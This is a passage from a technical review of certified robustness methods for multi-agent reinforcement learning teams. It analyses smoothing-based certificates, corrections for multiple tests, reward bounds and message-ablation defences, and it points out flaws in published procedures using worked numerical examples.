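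The algorithm then runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the products. It assigns a radius of 0 to every agent that fails the test, removes those agents, and sets D to the smallest radius among the remaining agents.

### What the corrected procedure proves

The problems below come from checking the published definitions, and the numerical examples illustrate them but are not reported results. *Assessment of the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)* (Mu, 2023), a doctoral thesis completed later that year, repeats the procedure unchanged and adds longer proofs.

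The theorem for the corrected procedure covers only the agents that pass. If robots A, B and C pass with radii of 10, 11 and 12.8 centimetres and D fails, the team radius becomes 10 centimetres, but the theorem doesn't cover D, which still acts. An error of a millimetre might change D's action and so change the joint action. The joint action has a certificate only if every agent passes. Removing a failed agent from the minimum can therefore raise the reported radius from 0 to 10 centimetres without making the team any safer.

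The multiplication also has the opposite of its intended effect. A larger factor increases the product, which makes the agent less likely to pass, so important agents are the most likely to drop out. Yet Mu and colleagues write that their team radius will "ignore the bound of agents with low impact". Suppose an unsteady robot drives forward on 45 percent of the noisy copies, stops on 40 percent and turns on the rest. No action has a majority, so the robot's p-value is close to 1. If its action matters and its factor is 2, it fails and the team radius ignores it. If its action is harmless and its factor is 0.001, it passes, and its radius of at most 0.6 centimetres becomes the team radius.

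The result also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies every importance factor by 100. For example, a robot with 5,120 of 10,000 votes has a p-value of about 0.008. With an importance factor of 0.5, the product is 0.004 and the robot can pass. Counting the same rewards in cents instead of euros raises the factor to 50 and the product to 0.4, so the robot fails.

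A factor can also be negative. If the robot usually drives forward although stopping would be better for the team, the Q-values in the earlier example swap and the factor becomes −0.5. A negative product is below every threshold, so the robot passes regardless of its votes.

These problems arise because the product is no longer a valid p-value. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value falls at or below any level t with probability at most t. Halving the p-value doubles this limit. Barber and Samworth describe a sound way to favour some hypotheses over others, in which each p-value is divided by a non-negative weight. The weights must average 1 and be fixed in advance. Benjamini-Hochberg then keeps its guarantee if the p-values are independent. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) likewise specifies the weights before anyone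 inspects the test statistics. The importance factor doesn't meet these conditions because it need not average 1 and depends on the same votes as the p-value.

The Bonferroni correction can also use weights and still keep its limit on the chance of any false positive, as *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control* (2008) notes. An operator who considers two of four robots critical could give those two weights of 1.5 each and the others 0.5 each. At α = 0.01, the threshold would be 0.00375 for each critical robot and 0.00125 for each of the others, and the four thresholds would still add up to 0.01. This makes the critical robots' tests easier to pass, whereas multiplying p-values by importance makes them harder to pass.

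Even with valid p-values, controlling the false discovery rate would not ensure that all the certificates hold at once. Suppose three robots have clear majorities and the fourth is exactly at the 50 percent boundary. The first three take the top three places in the ranking, so the fourth is tested against the last threshold, 4α/4 = 0.01, which is the same as with no correction. It passes wrongly 1 percent of the time, but the false discovery rate is only 0.25 percent because the error is one of four passes. If the same situation recurs independently over 50 steps, the chance of at least one false pass is about 39 percent.

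The algorithm uses the same samples to find the most common action and to test whether that action has a majority. When two actions each have a true probability of exactly one half, neither has a majority, but either can pass the test by chance. This raises the chance of a false pass from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Fischer and colleagues avoid this problem by using one set of samples to guess the most common action and another to test it.

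The test also checks only whether the vote share exceeds 50 percent, which is enough to justify a radius above zero. A radius of 12.8 centimetres needs a share of 90 percent. The radius is calculated from separate confidence bounds, which the correction for multiple tests does not cover. A team could therefore pass the corrected majority test at every step and still have radii that are too large.

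### What a plain correction costs

At the sample sizes that Mu and colleagues use, the Bonferroni correction reduces the certified radius only slightly, so the argument for Benjamini-Hochberg, that Bonferroni is too strict, does not hold. They draw 10,000 noisy observations. If all 10,000 votes agree, the one-sided lower bound on the true vote share is α^(1/10,000), and the radius is σ times Φ⁻¹ of that bound. At α = 0.01, the radius is 3.31σ. A Bonferroni correction that divides α by 200 reduces the radius to 3.09σ, a loss of less than 7 percent. The loss is smaller when the votes are more divided, because the vote share then limits the radius more than the confidence level does.

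| Votes for the leading action | Radius at α = 0.01 | Radius at α = 0.01/200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 3.31σ | 3.09σ |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 1.24σ | 1.21σ |
| 100 of 100 | 1.70σ | 1.31σ |

The last row shows that with 100 samples, correcting for 200 tests reduces the radius by more than a fifth. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), which studies smoothed policies for single agents, uses 100 samples and calls 10,000 impractical. For a team that has to vote quickly, the number of samples is a more serious constraint than the choice of correction.

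Fischer and colleagues make the test and the radius agree by choosing a vote share τ in advance. They test whether each component's true share exceeds τ, and give every component that passes the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). A radius is then false exactly when the test result is a false positive, so one correction covers both. They limit the chance of at least one false positive with either the Bonferroni correction or Holm's method. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the next with α/(N−1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. It never passes fewer tests than Bonferroni, and in their simulations its advantage grew with the number of components.

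With τ = 0.9, this procedure would give each of the four robots a radius of 1.28σ, or 12.8 centimetres. To pass, a robot would need about 9,120 of 10,000 votes with the Bonferroni correction for 200 tests, compared with about 9,070 for a single test at α = 0.01. If all four robots pass at all 50 steps, every joint action has a certificate, and the chance that any of them is false is at most 1 percent.

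Image segmentation suggests how far the Bonferroni correction scales. In one of Fischer and colleagues' experiments, the images have about two million pixels, each with its own test. With τ = 0.75, a pixel whose 100 samples all agree has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, well below the Bonferroni threshold of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at α = 0.001. In one setting, their method labelled 84 percent of pixels correctly with a certificate and abstained on 7 percent. Segmentation can often tolerate unlabelled pixels, but a robot must still choose an action. The comparison therefore supports using the correction for large teams, but not setting failed tests aside.

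A valid certificate does not guarantee the action of a deployed robot that votes with few samples. The certificate applies to the true majority under noise, which the robot can only estimate by sampling around a perturbed observation. If a 10-centimetre error has cut the true share for "forward" to 61 percent, "forward" fails to win a majority of 100 samples between 1 and 2 percent of the time. With 10,000 samples this would practically never happen, but four robots over 50 steps would need two million network evaluations.

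### Results for VDN and QMIX

Mu and colleagues tested teams trained with VDN and QMIX on two small grid games. In Checkers, two agents collect apples and avoid lemons. One agent earns the team 10 points per apple and loses 10 per lemon, while the other earns or loses 1, so the team does best if the second agent clears the lemons and leaves the apples to its partner. In Switch, four agents have to reach their homes through a corridor that only one can pass at a time. An appendix adds a third game, Traffic Junction, in which four or ten cars cross an intersection and can drive on or stop.

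In Checkers, the two agents trained with QMIX had similar radii at σ = 0.03, and the second agent had a slightly larger one at σ = 0.1. With VDN, the second agent's radius was always much larger than the first's. Mu and colleagues suggest that VDN's simple sum of values lets one agent settle for a lazier strategy once its partner has learned a useful one, but they do not test this explanation. A single team radius D would hide this gap because it would describe only the agent with the smaller radius.

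The corrected team radius can exceed the smallest individual agent's radius only when the procedure has removed an agent, and at those steps it does not certify the joint action. This happened at some steps in Switch, which has four agents. Mu and colleagues present the larger radius as an advantage because an agent with little influence no longer determines the result, but the algorithm as printed is more likely to remove an influential agent than a harmless one.

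The paper shows its per-step radii only in plots, but it lists the smallest radius found in each search for the worst team reward. The thesis has a longer list that includes Traffic Junction.

| Task | Agents | Algorithm | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2 | VDN | 0.0117 | 0.0221 | 0.0309 |
| Checkers | 2 | QMIX | 0.0144 | 0.0369 | 0.0384 |
| Switch | 4 | VDN | 0.0147 | 0.284 | 0.036 |
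| Switch | 4 | QMIX | 0.0173 | 0.0233 | 0.038 |
| Traffic Junction | 4 | VDN | 0.0171 | 0.0310 | 0.0536 |
| Traffic Junction | 4 | QMIX | 0.0150 | 0.0315 | 0.0501 |
| Traffic Junction | 10 | VDN | 0.0164 | 0.0347 | 0.0618 |
| Traffic Junction | 10 | QMIX | 0.0165 | 0.0398 | 0.0556 |

Both the paper and the thesis print a radius of 0.284, which must be a mistake, probably for 0.0284. With σ = 0.06, 10,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.01 give a radius of at most 0.199.

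The other radii are small. The thesis describes the observations in Checkers and Switch as colour images with values stored as bytes. If the networks receive those values scaled to between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.0117 permits a change of about three brightness levels out of 255 in a single value, or less in each if the attacker spreads the change over several values. Raising σ from 0.03 to 0.1, a factor of 3.3, multiplied the radii in Checkers and Switch by only 2.2 to 2.7.

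Mu and colleagues conclude that VDN is less robust than QMIX, and their Checkers results support this, with QMIX having the larger radius at all three noise levels. Across all four settings, QMIX has the larger radius in eight of the twelve comparisons and VDN in four, often by small margins. The search allows an agent that fails the test to take either of its two most common actions, so these radii do not always certify a single joint action. This may partly explain why the ten-car team's radii are about as large as the four-car team's.

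### Later work

The AAAI page for the paper shows no correction to the paper. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sought a lower bound on the expected total reward of smoothed policies and did not revisit the joint action. Segmentation research kept the stricter standard for simultaneous certificates. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) still uses the Bonferroni correction to limit the chance that even one certificate is false. The same correction could replace the importance-weighted test in Mu and colleagues' algorithm without changing how it draws samples.

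## How can a guarantee cover the team's total reward?

Certifying every action also certifies the return, but usually some actions aren't certified, so a guarantee on the return has to allow for those actions changing. One method simulates every action that an attack could cause and takes the lowest return, which works well when few actions are uncertified. Another has the agents act on noisy observations and bounds how far an attack can shift the distribution of their returns. This method applies to almost any team, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker perturbs more agents' observations.

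### Searching the episodes that an attack could cause

Wu and colleagues developed the search for single agents and called it CROP-LoRE. It generalises the certified radius. At each observation, the method ranks the actions by their scores (the rescaled average Q-values), p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on. If the error is shorter than

r_k = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p_{k+1})),

the agent's choice stays among its top k actions, because no lower-ranked action can overtake the first. With k = 1, this is the ordinary certified radius.

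For a given attack size ε, the search tries every action that an error of up to ε could cause at each step, which produces a tree of possible episodes. The lowest return in the tree is the guaranteed minimum for that ε. The search then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, adds the new branches and finds the lowest return again. For the warehouse robot, it might guarantee a return of at least 50 for errors up to 3 centimetres, 38 up to 5 centimetres and 12 up to 7 centimetres.

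The simulator must be deterministic and able to restore earlier states. If turning left leads to a collision 10 percent of the time, one visit to that branch will probably miss the collision, and the lowest return found will then be too high.

Mu and colleagues extended the search to teams. At each state, they count each agent's votes under noise. An agent that passes their importance-weighted majority test keeps its most common action, and one that fails may take either of its two most common actions. The search simulates every combination of these actions and continues from each resulting state until the episode ends. It reports the lowest total reward and the smallest radius it found. The guarantee covers only sensor errors within that radius, so a radius of 3 centimetres is not enough if the sensors can be off by 5.

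### Two likely actions can lose to a third

When the algorithm of Mu and colleagues treats two actions as possible for an agent, it uses the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the two actions' combined vote share. Within this radius, the two actions together keep at least half of the votes. But because they split those votes, a third action can still get more votes than either of them, and the search never simulates that action.

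Suppose σ = 0.1 metres and a robot drives forward on 45 percent of the noisy copies, turns left on 45 percent and stops on 10 percent. Forward and left have a combined share of 90 percent, so the stated radius is 12.8 centimetres. Suppose also that the robot stops whenever its distance reading is below a threshold, and otherwise uses an unrelated reading to choose between forward and left. An error that lowers the distance reading by 10 centimetres raises the share for "stop" to 39 percent and leaves the other two with about 31 percent each. The robot therefore stops, although the error is within the stated radius. Any error above 8.5 centimetres in the same direction has this effect.

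The formula of Wu and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares the first action with the third. With vote shares as the scores, it gives a radius of 5.8 centimetres here. It is also sound to require that the two actions together keep at least two thirds of the votes, because one of them then has at least a third and no other action can have more than a third. This requirement reduces the published radius by 0.43σ, to 8.5 centimetres in the example. Either condition is enough, so a corrected search could use whichever gives the larger radius.

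The correction could change the published results. The smallest radii that Mu and colleagues report for Checkers and Switch are between 0.31σ and 0.62σ, reading the misprinted 0.284 as 0.0284. Seven of these twelve radii are below 0.43σ, so the two-thirds condition would reduce them to zero if they came from a pair of actions. A radius from an agent with one certified action needs no correction.

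The printed algorithm also adds up the team's Q-values instead of its rewards. Since a Q-value includes expected future rewards, this counts later rewards more than once. In a three-step episode with a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, the Q-values are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6, but the return is 3. The published totals look like ordinary game scores, so the mistake may be only in the printed algorithm.

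### The size of the tree

Each uncertain agent doubles the number of joint actions to try. Four uncertain agents give 16 branches per step, or about 10¹² episodes over ten steps. At a millisecond per episode, simulating them all would take about 35 years. If only one agent is uncertain at each step, the same ten steps give 1,024 episodes. The correction for multiple tests also has to cover every state in the tree, not just those in one episode.

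Pruning shortens the search by abandoning any branch whose accumulated reward already exceeds the lowest complete return found. If rewards are never negative, that branch's final return must also be higher, so abandoning it cannot change the answer. Negative rewards make pruning unsafe because the search may discard the branch with the lowest return. Suppose the lowest complete return found is 12 and another branch has accumulated 15 after five steps. The search would abandon that branch, even though a later collision with a reward of -10 could reduce its return to 5.

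Adding a constant to every reward makes them all non-negative, but if episodes differ in length, the constant raises the totals of longer ones more, and this can change which episode is worst. A safer rule allows for the largest possible future loss. If 20 steps remain and none can lower the total by more than 1, a branch with a total of 35 cannot end below 15, so the search can abandon it once it has found an episode with a total of 15 or less. Neither rule helps much when the team earns its only reward at the end, because all branches have the same total until then.

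Wu and colleagues also store results for states that the search has already explored. In a small environment, this can save far more computation than pruning. For example, four robots on a grid of 20 cells can stand in only 116,280 arrangements. If their positions are the whole state and the robots have no memory, the search needs to collect votes at most once for each arrangement, however many paths lead there. Robots with memory may act differently in the same arrangement depending on what they saw earlier, so the search can reuse fewer results.

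### Results of the search

Mu and colleagues ran the search on Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. They compared the certified returns with the returns under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that uses the network's gradients to look for harmful perturbations. Each cell below gives the certified return first and the return under attack second.

| Task | Algorithm | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.1 |
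|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | VDN | 79.84 / 79.84 | 79.84 / 79.84 | 79.84 / 79.84 |
| Checkers | QMIX | 19.96 / 19.96 | 19.96 / 19.96 | 19.96 / 19.96 |
| Switch | VDN | 19.4 / 19.4 | 14.4 / 19.4 | 14 / 14.4 |
| Switch | QMIX | −20 / −20 | −20 / −20 | −20 / −20 |

The bound equals the return under attack in ten of the twelve cases. If the certificates are valid, the bound is exact for those attack sizes. However, the two are also equal when a small attack changes nothing, and in Checkers the returns are the same at every noise level. The two differ only for VDN on Switch, by 5 points at σ = 0.06 and by 0.4 at σ = 0.1. In those two cases, the worst case could be anywhere between the bound and the return under attack.

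The QMIX team's certified return of −20 on Switch is weak evidence about its robustness. VDN teams earned between 14 and 19.4 on the same task, so the QMIX team probably had not learned it, and an attack could lower its return only a little. The negative total also conflicts with the paper's statement that the researchers made all step rewards non-negative. They turned pruning off for this team and ran every episode to the end.

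The Checkers results show why a radius alone is a poor basis for choosing a team. At σ = 0.03, QMIX has the larger radius, 0.0144 compared with 0.0117 for VDN. But for any error up to 0.0117, the VDN team's guaranteed return is four times that of the QMIX team. QMIX has the better guarantee only for errors between 0.0117 and 0.0144, where VDN has none.

### The comparison with CROP on Freeway

Mu and colleagues also compared their method with CROP-LoRE on the single-agent game Freeway, using the same search structure, 200 steps and α = 0.05. Their method gave higher certified returns than CROP-LoRE for agents trained with two versions of SA-MDP, the regularised training method of Zhang and colleagues.

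One reason is that they counted votes, while CROP averages Q-values. In the earlier example with top averages of 8 and 7 and σ = 0.1, CROP's radius was 0.016. If the best action wins on 99 percent of the noisy copies, counting votes gives a radius of 0.23. Averaging gives a larger radius than voting when an action wins only slightly more than half the votes but has a much higher Q-value than the others whenever it wins.

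The two methods therefore certify different policies, one following the vote and the other the average, so a higher certified return could come from a better policy or a tighter proof. Mu and colleagues also leave out of their search any action that never received a vote. With 10,000 samples at α = 0.05, such an action could still have a true share of 0.03 percent, and an attack could increase it. A sound search can ignore the action only for attacks below a certain size.

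### Smoothing the whole episode

The policy smoothing method of Kumar and colleagues does not require knowing which actions change. At each step, the agent adds Gaussian noise to its observation once and acts on the result without taking a vote, so each decision needs only one network evaluation. The researchers run many such episodes without an attacker and record the returns.

Let p be the probability that the return reaches some value x in these unattacked episodes. If an attacker can add perturbations with a total length of at most B over the whole episode, the probability of reaching x is still at least

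Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the same formula as for a vote under noise, with an episode in place of a single decision. The proof is harder because the attacker can watch how the agent responds to the noise and adapt later perturbations, so the sum of noise and perturbation is no longer a Gaussian with a shifted centre. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound still holds. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on one number in the first observation. For example, a robot might use that number to choose between two aisles, one of which makes delivery impossible.

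Kumar and colleagues bound the expected return by applying the formula to every possible threshold. Suppose a team earns 0, 50 or 100 in each episode. Without an attack, it earns at least 50 in 99 percent of episodes and 100 in 80 percent, so its mean return is 89.5. Under an attack with B/σ = 1.41, the team still earns at least 50 in at least 82 percent of episodes and 100 in at least 28 percent, which guarantees a mean return of at least about 55.

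Wu and colleagues proposed two bounds of this kind for an attacker who can use up to ε at every step, so B = ε√H over H steps. Their bound on the mean subtracts √(2/π) × B/σ times the range of possible returns. In the example, this is 113 points, which gives a useless guarantee of −23. Their other bound guarantees that the p-th percentile of returns under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile p′ of the unattacked returns. In their experiments, it was much tighter than the bound on the mean.

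### How the bound changes with team size

Kumar and colleagues left multi-agent settings to future work, but the extension is short. Suppose an attacker can perturb the observations of N agents by up to ε each at every step, and each of those agents adds its own independent noise. Joining their observations into one vector turns the team into a single agent as far as the proof is concerned. There are NH perturbations, each no longer than ε, so their total length is at most √(NHε²) = ε√(NH). The percentile formula becomes

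p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√(NH)/σ).

When p = 0.5, ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and H = 200, an attack on one agent gives p′ = 0.079, so the median return under attack is at least the 7.9th percentile of returns without an attack. With four attacked agents, p′ falls to 0.0023, which lowers the guarantee to the 0.23rd percentile.

Such low percentiles take many episodes to estimate. The lowest of n returns is at or below the required percentile with probability at least 1 − (1 − p′)ⁿ. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes 37 episodes when one agent is attacked and 1,280 when four are. The last column below shows the guarantee, ignoring sampling error, for a team that succeeds in 99 percent of its unattacked episodes.

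| Attacked agents | p′ for the median | Episodes needed | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 37 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 131 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.0023 | 1,280 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.000004 | About 770,000 | 1.6% |

With the minimum number of episodes, the guarantee is the lowest return among them. More episodes can improve it. With 10,000 episodes and four attacked agents, the sixteenth-lowest return is a valid bound on the median at the same confidence.

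The guarantee weakens because each extra agent adds to the attacker's total budget. If the attacker instead has one budget B for the whole team and episode, the formula no longer depends on the number of agents. Doubling σ would also offset an increase from one attacked agent to four, but the robots would then have to act on readings with twice as much noise.

The formula does not model how errors spread, because it treats the return as the end result of everything that happens in the episode. If a false reading makes one robot block another, or stays in a robot's memory for ten steps, the relationship between observations and return already includes the effect. The proof by Kumar and colleagues holds even if the process is not Markovian, that is, if the future depends on the whole past and not just on the current state. The guarantee also covers messages computed from the noisy observations,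 but not messages that the attacker changes directly.

The drawback is that the bound assumes the worst possible spread for every team. If four voting robots have certified radii of 12.8 centimetres throughout an episode, errors of 1 centimetre cannot change their return. With the same noise, policy smoothing guarantees only that their median return under those errors is at least the 0.23rd percentile of their error-free returns. Policy smoothing is most useful where some actions lack certificates and the search would be too large, or where the environment is random.

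Kumar and colleagues tested single agents on CartPole (balancing a pole), Mountain Car, Freeway and a one-round version of Pong. On CartPole and Pong, the guaranteed average return of the smoothed agent was higher than the return of an undefended agent under an actual attack. The smoothed agents performed much better under attack than the certificates guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. For full games of Pong, the certificates did not scale with the length of the game.

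### ReCePS and guarantees for risk-averse users

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the separate thresholds with one optimisation problem. It first bounds how far an attack can move the probability distribution over whole episodes, using distance measures called f-divergences. It then finds the lowest expected return among all distributions within that distance. This is a convex problem with two unknowns, so standard software can solve it. The paper uses 1,000 episodes to choose the two unknowns and 10,000 more to compute a bound with 99 percent confidence.

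ReCePS reports tighter bounds than those of Kumar and colleagues for large attack budgets on CartPole and Freeway, especially on Freeway. This advantage shrank as σ increased. On CartPole, the ReCePS calculation took 0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039 for the earlier method.

Any valid improvement must come from handling the samples or thresholds more efficiently, not from a stronger worst-case argument. For any distribution of unattacked returns, there is an environment in which the return depends only on the first number the agent observes and rises steadily with it. An attacker who lowers that number by B makes every threshold probability fall exactly to the limit given by Kumar and colleagues. So when the probabilities at every threshold are known exactly, no valid method that uses only the distribution of returns can guarantee a higher mean.

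ReCePS also covers attacks limited by the sum of absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm) and attacks that change a limited number of actions. Its printed formula for ℓ₁ attacks is wrong because it gives a distance of 0.32 between the attacked and unattacked distributions even with no perturbation. Li and colleagues prove the correct limit, 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, which is zero in that case.

Li and colleagues built on ReCePS to give guarantees for users who dislike variable returns. They replace the mean return with (1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], where β is negative and a more negative value means more aversion to risk. For example, a team that always earns 50 has the same mean return as a team that earns 0 or 100 with equal probability, but with β = −0.02 the first scores 50 and the second scores 28.

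Li and colleagues assume in their derivation that the attacker perturbs only the first state. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues justifies this assumption for limits on the ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ norm, the two that Li and colleagues tested. They state their framework for every ℓ_p norm with finite p, but the assumption needs a separate proof for p above 2, because an attacker can then get a larger total Euclidean length by spreading perturbations over many steps.

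Neither the ReCePS paper nor the 2026 study tested a team. The ℓ₂ versions of both bounds could use the team budget ε√(NH), but they would weaken in the same way as the attacker reaches more agents.

Li and colleagues also found that training agents to avoid risk can raise the guarantee. In the game Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem, these agents generally had higher certified returns than agents trained only to maximize the mean return, particularly against large attacks. On Lunar Lander, the guarantees improved as training became more cautious, with β going from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell at −0.8. The maintenance problem suggests a reason for both effects. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading of its condition is less likely to change the decision, but an overly cautious agent loses reward on unnecessary repairs.

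## What can be guaranteed when agents rely on each other's messages?

An agent can often guarantee that uncorrupted messages support its action when an attacker corrupts only a minority of the messages it receives. The main method is the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), from *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning Against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). AME runs the agent's policy on many small subsets of its messages and combines the results by vote. It works best when several teammates report the same facts. It does not protect an agent's actions when the agent's own sensors are wrong, and it can fail when teammates have to choose the same action.

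### A vote over subsets of messages

Suppose nine warehouse robots each receive eight messages at every step. An attacker can replace up to C of the eight with anything, and the receiver doesn't know which ones were replaced. Unlike a certified radius, which limits the size of a change, this threat model limits only how many messages change. It therefore covers an attacker who swaps one word for another or sends coordinates from the far end of the building.

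The policy trains on unattacked messages. At each training step, it receives the robot's own observation history and k of the eight messages, picked at random. At decision time, the robot runs the same network on every subset of k messages and takes the most common action. With k = 2 there are 28 pairs, so each decision needs 28 network evaluations. Unlike smoothing, this has no sampling error, because the robot tries every pair.

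If C = 2, six messages are honest, and they form 15 clean pairs. The other 13 pairs contain at least one corrupted message, and in the worst case the attacker controls all 13 votes. An action with more than 13 votes must therefore have a vote from at least one clean pair. In general, the winning action needs more than

(N−1 choose k) − (N−1−C choose k)

votes, where N is the number of agents. The robot can check this at every step by counting votes, without finding out which messages are false. If no action has enough votes, the robot still has to act, but without a certificate.

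An attacker can try to make the check fail by giving its votes to an action that no clean pair supports. The robot is guaranteed to pass the check only if enough clean subsets agree, which gets harder as k grows. The table shows the requirements for nine robots and two corrupted messages.

| k | Subsets | Clean subsets | Votes needed | Clean subsets that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
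| 2 | 28 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | 37 | Impossible |

With k = 3, the attacker controls 36 votes and can defeat all 20 clean subsets even when they are unanimous.

### What the vote certifies

The certified action is one that at least one clean subset would have produced, but it may differ from the action the robot would have taken without the attack. Suppose that before the attack 20 pairs vote to drive forward and 8 vote to turn left, and that 10 of the 15 clean pairs vote forward and 5 vote left. If the attacker makes the other 13 pairs vote left, left wins by 18 to 10. The certificate holds because left has more than the 13 votes the attacker controls, but the attacker has still changed the action from forward to left. The action is certain to stay the same if all 28 pairs agreed before the attack, because the 15 clean votes then outnumber the attacker's 13. If even one clean pair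 disagreed, the attacker could force a tie of 14 to 14.

For continuous actions such as speeds, AME takes the median of the subsets' outputs, separately for each coordinate. This requires more than half of the subsets to be clean:

(N−1−C choose k) > ½ (N−1 choose k).

With k = 2, 15 of 28 pairs are clean, which is just enough to protect the median. The median of 28 values is the average of the 14th and 15th smallest, and both are clean even if the attacker sets its 13 values to extremely high speeds. With k = 3, only 20 of 56 subsets are clean and the condition fails. For k = 1, the condition holds if fewer than half of the messages are corrupted. A designer can check the condition before deployment because it depends only on N, C and k.

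The resulting certificate guarantees that each coordinate of the action lies between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets produced. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving at 45 miles per hour when honest messages suggest 40 and 50. They also acknowledge that the range can contain unsafe actions. Suppose a robot faces a pillar, and eight clean pairs steer left (−1) while seven steer right (+1). If the attacker's 13 votes are all 0, the median is 0, which is within the certified range, and the robot drives straight into the pillar.

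### From actions to returns

Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound on the return under attack for discrete actions. If both conditions hold at every step, this return is at least the lowest that the policy could get without an attack when it acts on one random subset of messages per step. The bound holds because every action taken under attack is one that the policy could also choose from some subset of clean messages, so the same episode could have happened without the attacker. The theorem covers one agent and assumes that its teammates follow fixed policies.

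They suggest estimating this lowest return by running the policy during training, but random runs can give an estimate that is much too high. Suppose that at every step, 2 of a robot's 28 pairs would make it turn into a wall. If the robot acts on a random pair at each step, it turns wrongly on 7 percent of steps. But if the 2 wrong pairs are both clean during an attack, the attacker can add its 13 votes to theirs, and the wrong turn wins by 15 to 13 with a valid certificate. The attacker can do this at all 200 steps of an episode, while random runs would almost never include an episode with a wrong turn at every step.

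The bound for continuous actions subtracts

(ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ)

from the expected return without an attack. Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the certified range, V_max is the largest possible absolute return, and ε_P is the largest total difference that two such actions make to the probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, V_max is 100. Even if ε_R is 0, an ε_P of 0.01 subtracts 99 points from a return that cannot exceed 100. In a deterministic environment, two speeds that lead to slightly different positions already have ε_P = 2. The bound is therefore useless for most robots, although the certificate for each action remains valid.

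### Tests beyond the certified number of attackers

Sun and colleagues tested AME on two tasks with fixed communication rules. In FoodCollector, nine agents search for food of their own colour, avoid poison, and tell each other when they see food of another agent's colour. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and share the demand they observe. Both experiments used k = 2, which satisfies the continuous condition for two corrupted messages but not for three.

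Some attacks followed simple rules. In FoodCollector, the attacker set every number in a message to 1 or −1 at random. In InventoryManager, it shuffled the demand figures, swapped the highest and lowest, or mirrored them around their average. A stronger attacker used reinforcement learning to find messages that minimised the reward of one chosen victim.

With one or two corrupted messages, AME's reward stayed close to its reward without an attack. With three, AME still did better than an undefended agent and an adversarially trained one. Both of these agents sometimes did worse under the learned attack than an agent that ignored messages. Adversarial training gave no clear benefit, possibly because the false messages differed so much from honest ones and could come from any sender.

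In a third test, nine agents worked together to identify a handwritten digit. Each saw a 5-by-5-pixel patch and had five steps to move around and share messages that they had learned to write. AME again held up better against learned attacks. It also performed well when six of the eight messages were random. Only one of the 28 pairs of messages is clean then, so a majority of clean votes cannot explain the result. A likelier reason is that random messages rarely push many pairs towards the same wrong answer.

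FoodCollector and InventoryManager are easier than most team tasks because one agent's actions do not affect the others. The experiments measured the victim's own reward, so they provide little evidence of whether AME keeps a collision or a blocked aisle from disrupting the rest of the team.

### When the sender's sensors are wrong

An attacker who falsifies robot A's observation may change A's messages to all its teammates, but each teammate receives only one message from A. The attack therefore counts as one corrupted message per receiver, however large the sensor error is. With k = 2 and C = 2, AME limits the influence that two senders with falsified observations have on each of their teammates.

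A's own action has no such protection, because A's false observation is an input to all 28 of its votes. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attack on every robot's sensors, because even small errors could change all eight messages, which would make C 8. A possible remedy is for robots to choose messages from a short list, such as "aisle clear" and "aisle blocked", and to certify that choice by smoothing, as for an action. Only senders without a certificate would then count towards C.

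The count also assumes that an error in one message doesn't spread to others. If A misreads a distance and tells every other robot, and they pass it on at the next step, all eight messages that a robot receives may contain A's error. In a network where A forwards messages from B and C, an attacker who controls A can corrupt three messages at once. The safe approach is to count independent sources and let robots send only their own observations. Agents in FoodCollector and InventoryManager follow that rule.

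Memory causes the same problem within one robot, because a stored false message can affect later votes by subsets whose current messages are all uncorrupted. In the digit task, each agent's memory includes messages from earlier steps, so a subset's vote at the fifth step can be wrong even if every message it receives at that step is uncorrupted. A robot could keep 28 separate memories, one for each pair of senders, but an attacker could still contaminate all of them by corrupting different senders at different steps.

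### The cost of small subsets

A small subset size k makes an agent more robust but gives each vote less information. In FoodCollector, Sun and colleagues found that larger subsets raised the reward when there was no attack but weakened the defence. They recommend the largest k that satisfies the continuous condition.

Larger teams can use larger subsets. With 30 agents and three corrupted messages, the largest valid subset size k is 5, which gives 118,755 subsets, but AME can use a random sample of them. For continuous actions, most of 1,000 randomly chosen subsets are clean with a probability above 99.9 percent per decision. Sampling helps a team of nine robots much less, because only a narrow majority of its 28 pairs are clean. If five of those pairs are chosen at random, most of the five are clean only 57 percent of the time.

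The corresponding formula for discrete actions wrongly treats the winning vote count as fixed, although the count depends on which subsets the robot draws. If the corrupted subsets all agree and the clean ones all differ, the attacker may be behind every win by three votes, whatever probability the formula gives. Choosing the required number of votes before drawing the subsets fixes the error.

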